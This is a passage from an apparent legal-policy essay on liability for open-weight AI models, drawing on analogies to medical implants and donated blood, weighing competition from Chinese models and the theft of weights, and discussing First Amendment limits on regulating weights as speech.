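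This is a sensible way to deal with a bank's faulty chatbot, but it offers very little to people harmed through the use of stolen weights, because no company is selling a product and the victims may never find the thief. Ramaswamy and Perault also accept that when lawmakers require disclosure, the duty should usually fall on whoever did the pre-training, since later developers may not have the information. The same reasoning supports making the original developer liable for dangers that only it could have discovered.

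The best support for the claim that liability would discourage open releases comes from medical implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a sudden increase in the liability risk of companies that supplied polymers to implant makers. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' own patenting in polymers hardly changed. Implants were a small market for a large chemical company, so it could stop supplying them without losing much. A company that publishes weights for free is in a similar position. It could keep training models but stop publishing them, and most of the loss would fall on the start-ups and researchers who had relied on them. However, liability does not always have this effect. The earlier studies that Galasso and colleagues review found that, on average, higher liability risk was associated with more research spending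 and more patents.

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that a free release doesn't deserve special treatment. Many people assume that the label "open source" brings immunity, an assumption Choi traces to the discredited idea that charities should not have to pay for the harm they do. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) compares free releases to donated food and blood. The common law did not treat donors differently because they were generous, though legislatures later gave them limited protection.

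Choi argues for reasonable care, and the history of donated blood poses a problem for anyone who wants strict liability instead. In 1970 the Illinois Supreme Court held a hospital strictly liable for blood contaminated with hepatitis, and the state legislature quickly reversed the rule. Most states now require proof of negligence in such cases, because patients needed blood and strict liability might have reduced the supply. The main argument for protecting open models is also that strict liability might reduce their supply. A supporter of strict liability could answer that a bad unit of blood harms one patient, while a published model might harm thousands of people who never received it.

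*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues against classing models as simply open or closed, because a developer can publish its training data, code, weights, system prompts and operating records separately and to different degrees. It also argues that existing liability law encourages the wrong kinds of openness. A developer that publishes weights "as is" gives up control and can then argue that it did not cause later harm, while publishing safety tests gives potential plaintiffs evidence. The paper proposes penalising the reckless distribution of dangerous components while protecting developers who share the information outsiders need for an audit.

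A penalty for training is the same whether or not the developer later releases the weights, whereas the damages it can expect to pay depend on that choice. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe if the developer keeps the weights, and a 0.5 per cent chance if it publishes them. Publication would add $200 million to the developer's expected damages. If it would bring in only $100 million of extra business, the developer will keep the weights.

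That may be the wrong result for society. If outsiders would gain $300 million from the open model, the total benefit of publishing would be $400 million, twice the additional harm. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models would have saved consumers $25 billion in 2025, so the gains to outsiders may be large. It is also hard to reward developers for these gains, because nobody pays to download the weights.

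Nobel and colleagues warn that broad liability would drive out individuals and small teams who cannot afford a lawsuit, leaving the largest companies with even more power. A compute threshold would protect people who train small models. It would not help those who depend on a large company's published weights, who would lose the means to examine a capable model from the inside. The public would then lose safety research that the developers may not want to do themselves.

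### What an American rule could achieve

Chinese companies already lead in open models. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80 per cent of developers building with open tools use Chinese ones, and that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times by January 2026. Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were, on average, about three months behind the leading models in October 2025.

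If the United States stopped American companies from publishing weights, people could still download capable free models from Alibaba or DeepSeek. A rule that affected only American open releases would therefore do little to delay the spread of dangerous abilities as long as Chinese companies kept publishing. A rule that slowed all American training might delay it more, since Chinese developers build partly on American work. Nobel and colleagues note that DeepSeek used Meta's open Llama models to create some of its own. But that rule would also slow the American companies whose models defenders use, and nobody could recall weights that people have already downloaded.

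An American rule would be more useful against theft. If open models are about three months behind, someone who steals a leading American model gets its abilities about three months before they could download an equivalent, and even earlier if the stolen model has not been released. If the theft is prevented, defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws. The companies with the most valuable weights are mostly American, and American courts can reach their property.

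Harm from open models is harder to compensate fairly. Suppose an American company publishes a base model, a Chinese company makes it much better at biology, and someone uses the result to kill 300 people in Ohio. If both companies are frontier developers, the ARCH Act would let the victims' families collect full damages from the American company, which would then have to pursue the Chinese one for its share. The families would be paid, but American companies would have another reason not to publish their models, and Chinese models would gain still more of the market.

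### Weights as speech

The First Amendment may limit how American lawmakers can regulate publication. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government treated the program as a weapon and required an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal trial court held in 1996 that source code is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

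*Bernstein* is therefore weak authority even for source code, and weights are further from ordinary speech. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody writes a model's weights or can read them. Nobel and colleagues consider the question unsettled. They cite Rozenshtein, who denies that there is any general right to distribute weights, and Michael Paradis, who thinks most regulation of language models should face the strictest constitutional test.

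Training should be easier to regulate than publishing, because a company that trains a model and stores it has not communicated anything to anyone. A developer could still argue that training is protected, since the Supreme Court said in 2011 that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". It could also compare computing power to the ink and paper that newspapers used, because the Court struck down a special tax on those in 1983. The government would reply that the ink tax singled out the press, while a training rule targets dangerous abilities and applies whatever opinions a model might express.

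The outcome of that argument could depend on how the law defines a covered model. A compute threshold is the safest definition constitutionally because it is unrelated to content, but it is also one of the crudest. A law aimed at models that give instructions for making pathogens comes closer to regulating information. It should be easier to defend a law aimed at models that can break into computers by themselves, because that law concerns what a machine does.

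Courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, so they would be more likely to strike down a licensing requirement for releasing weights than liability for damages afterwards. But in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not make publishers liable for defamation without some proof of fault, which strict liability does not require. If judges gave published weights the same protection, they might strike down the ARCH Act's open-weight clause. A claim over stolen weights would be much safer from this challenge, because the developer had been trying to keep them secret.
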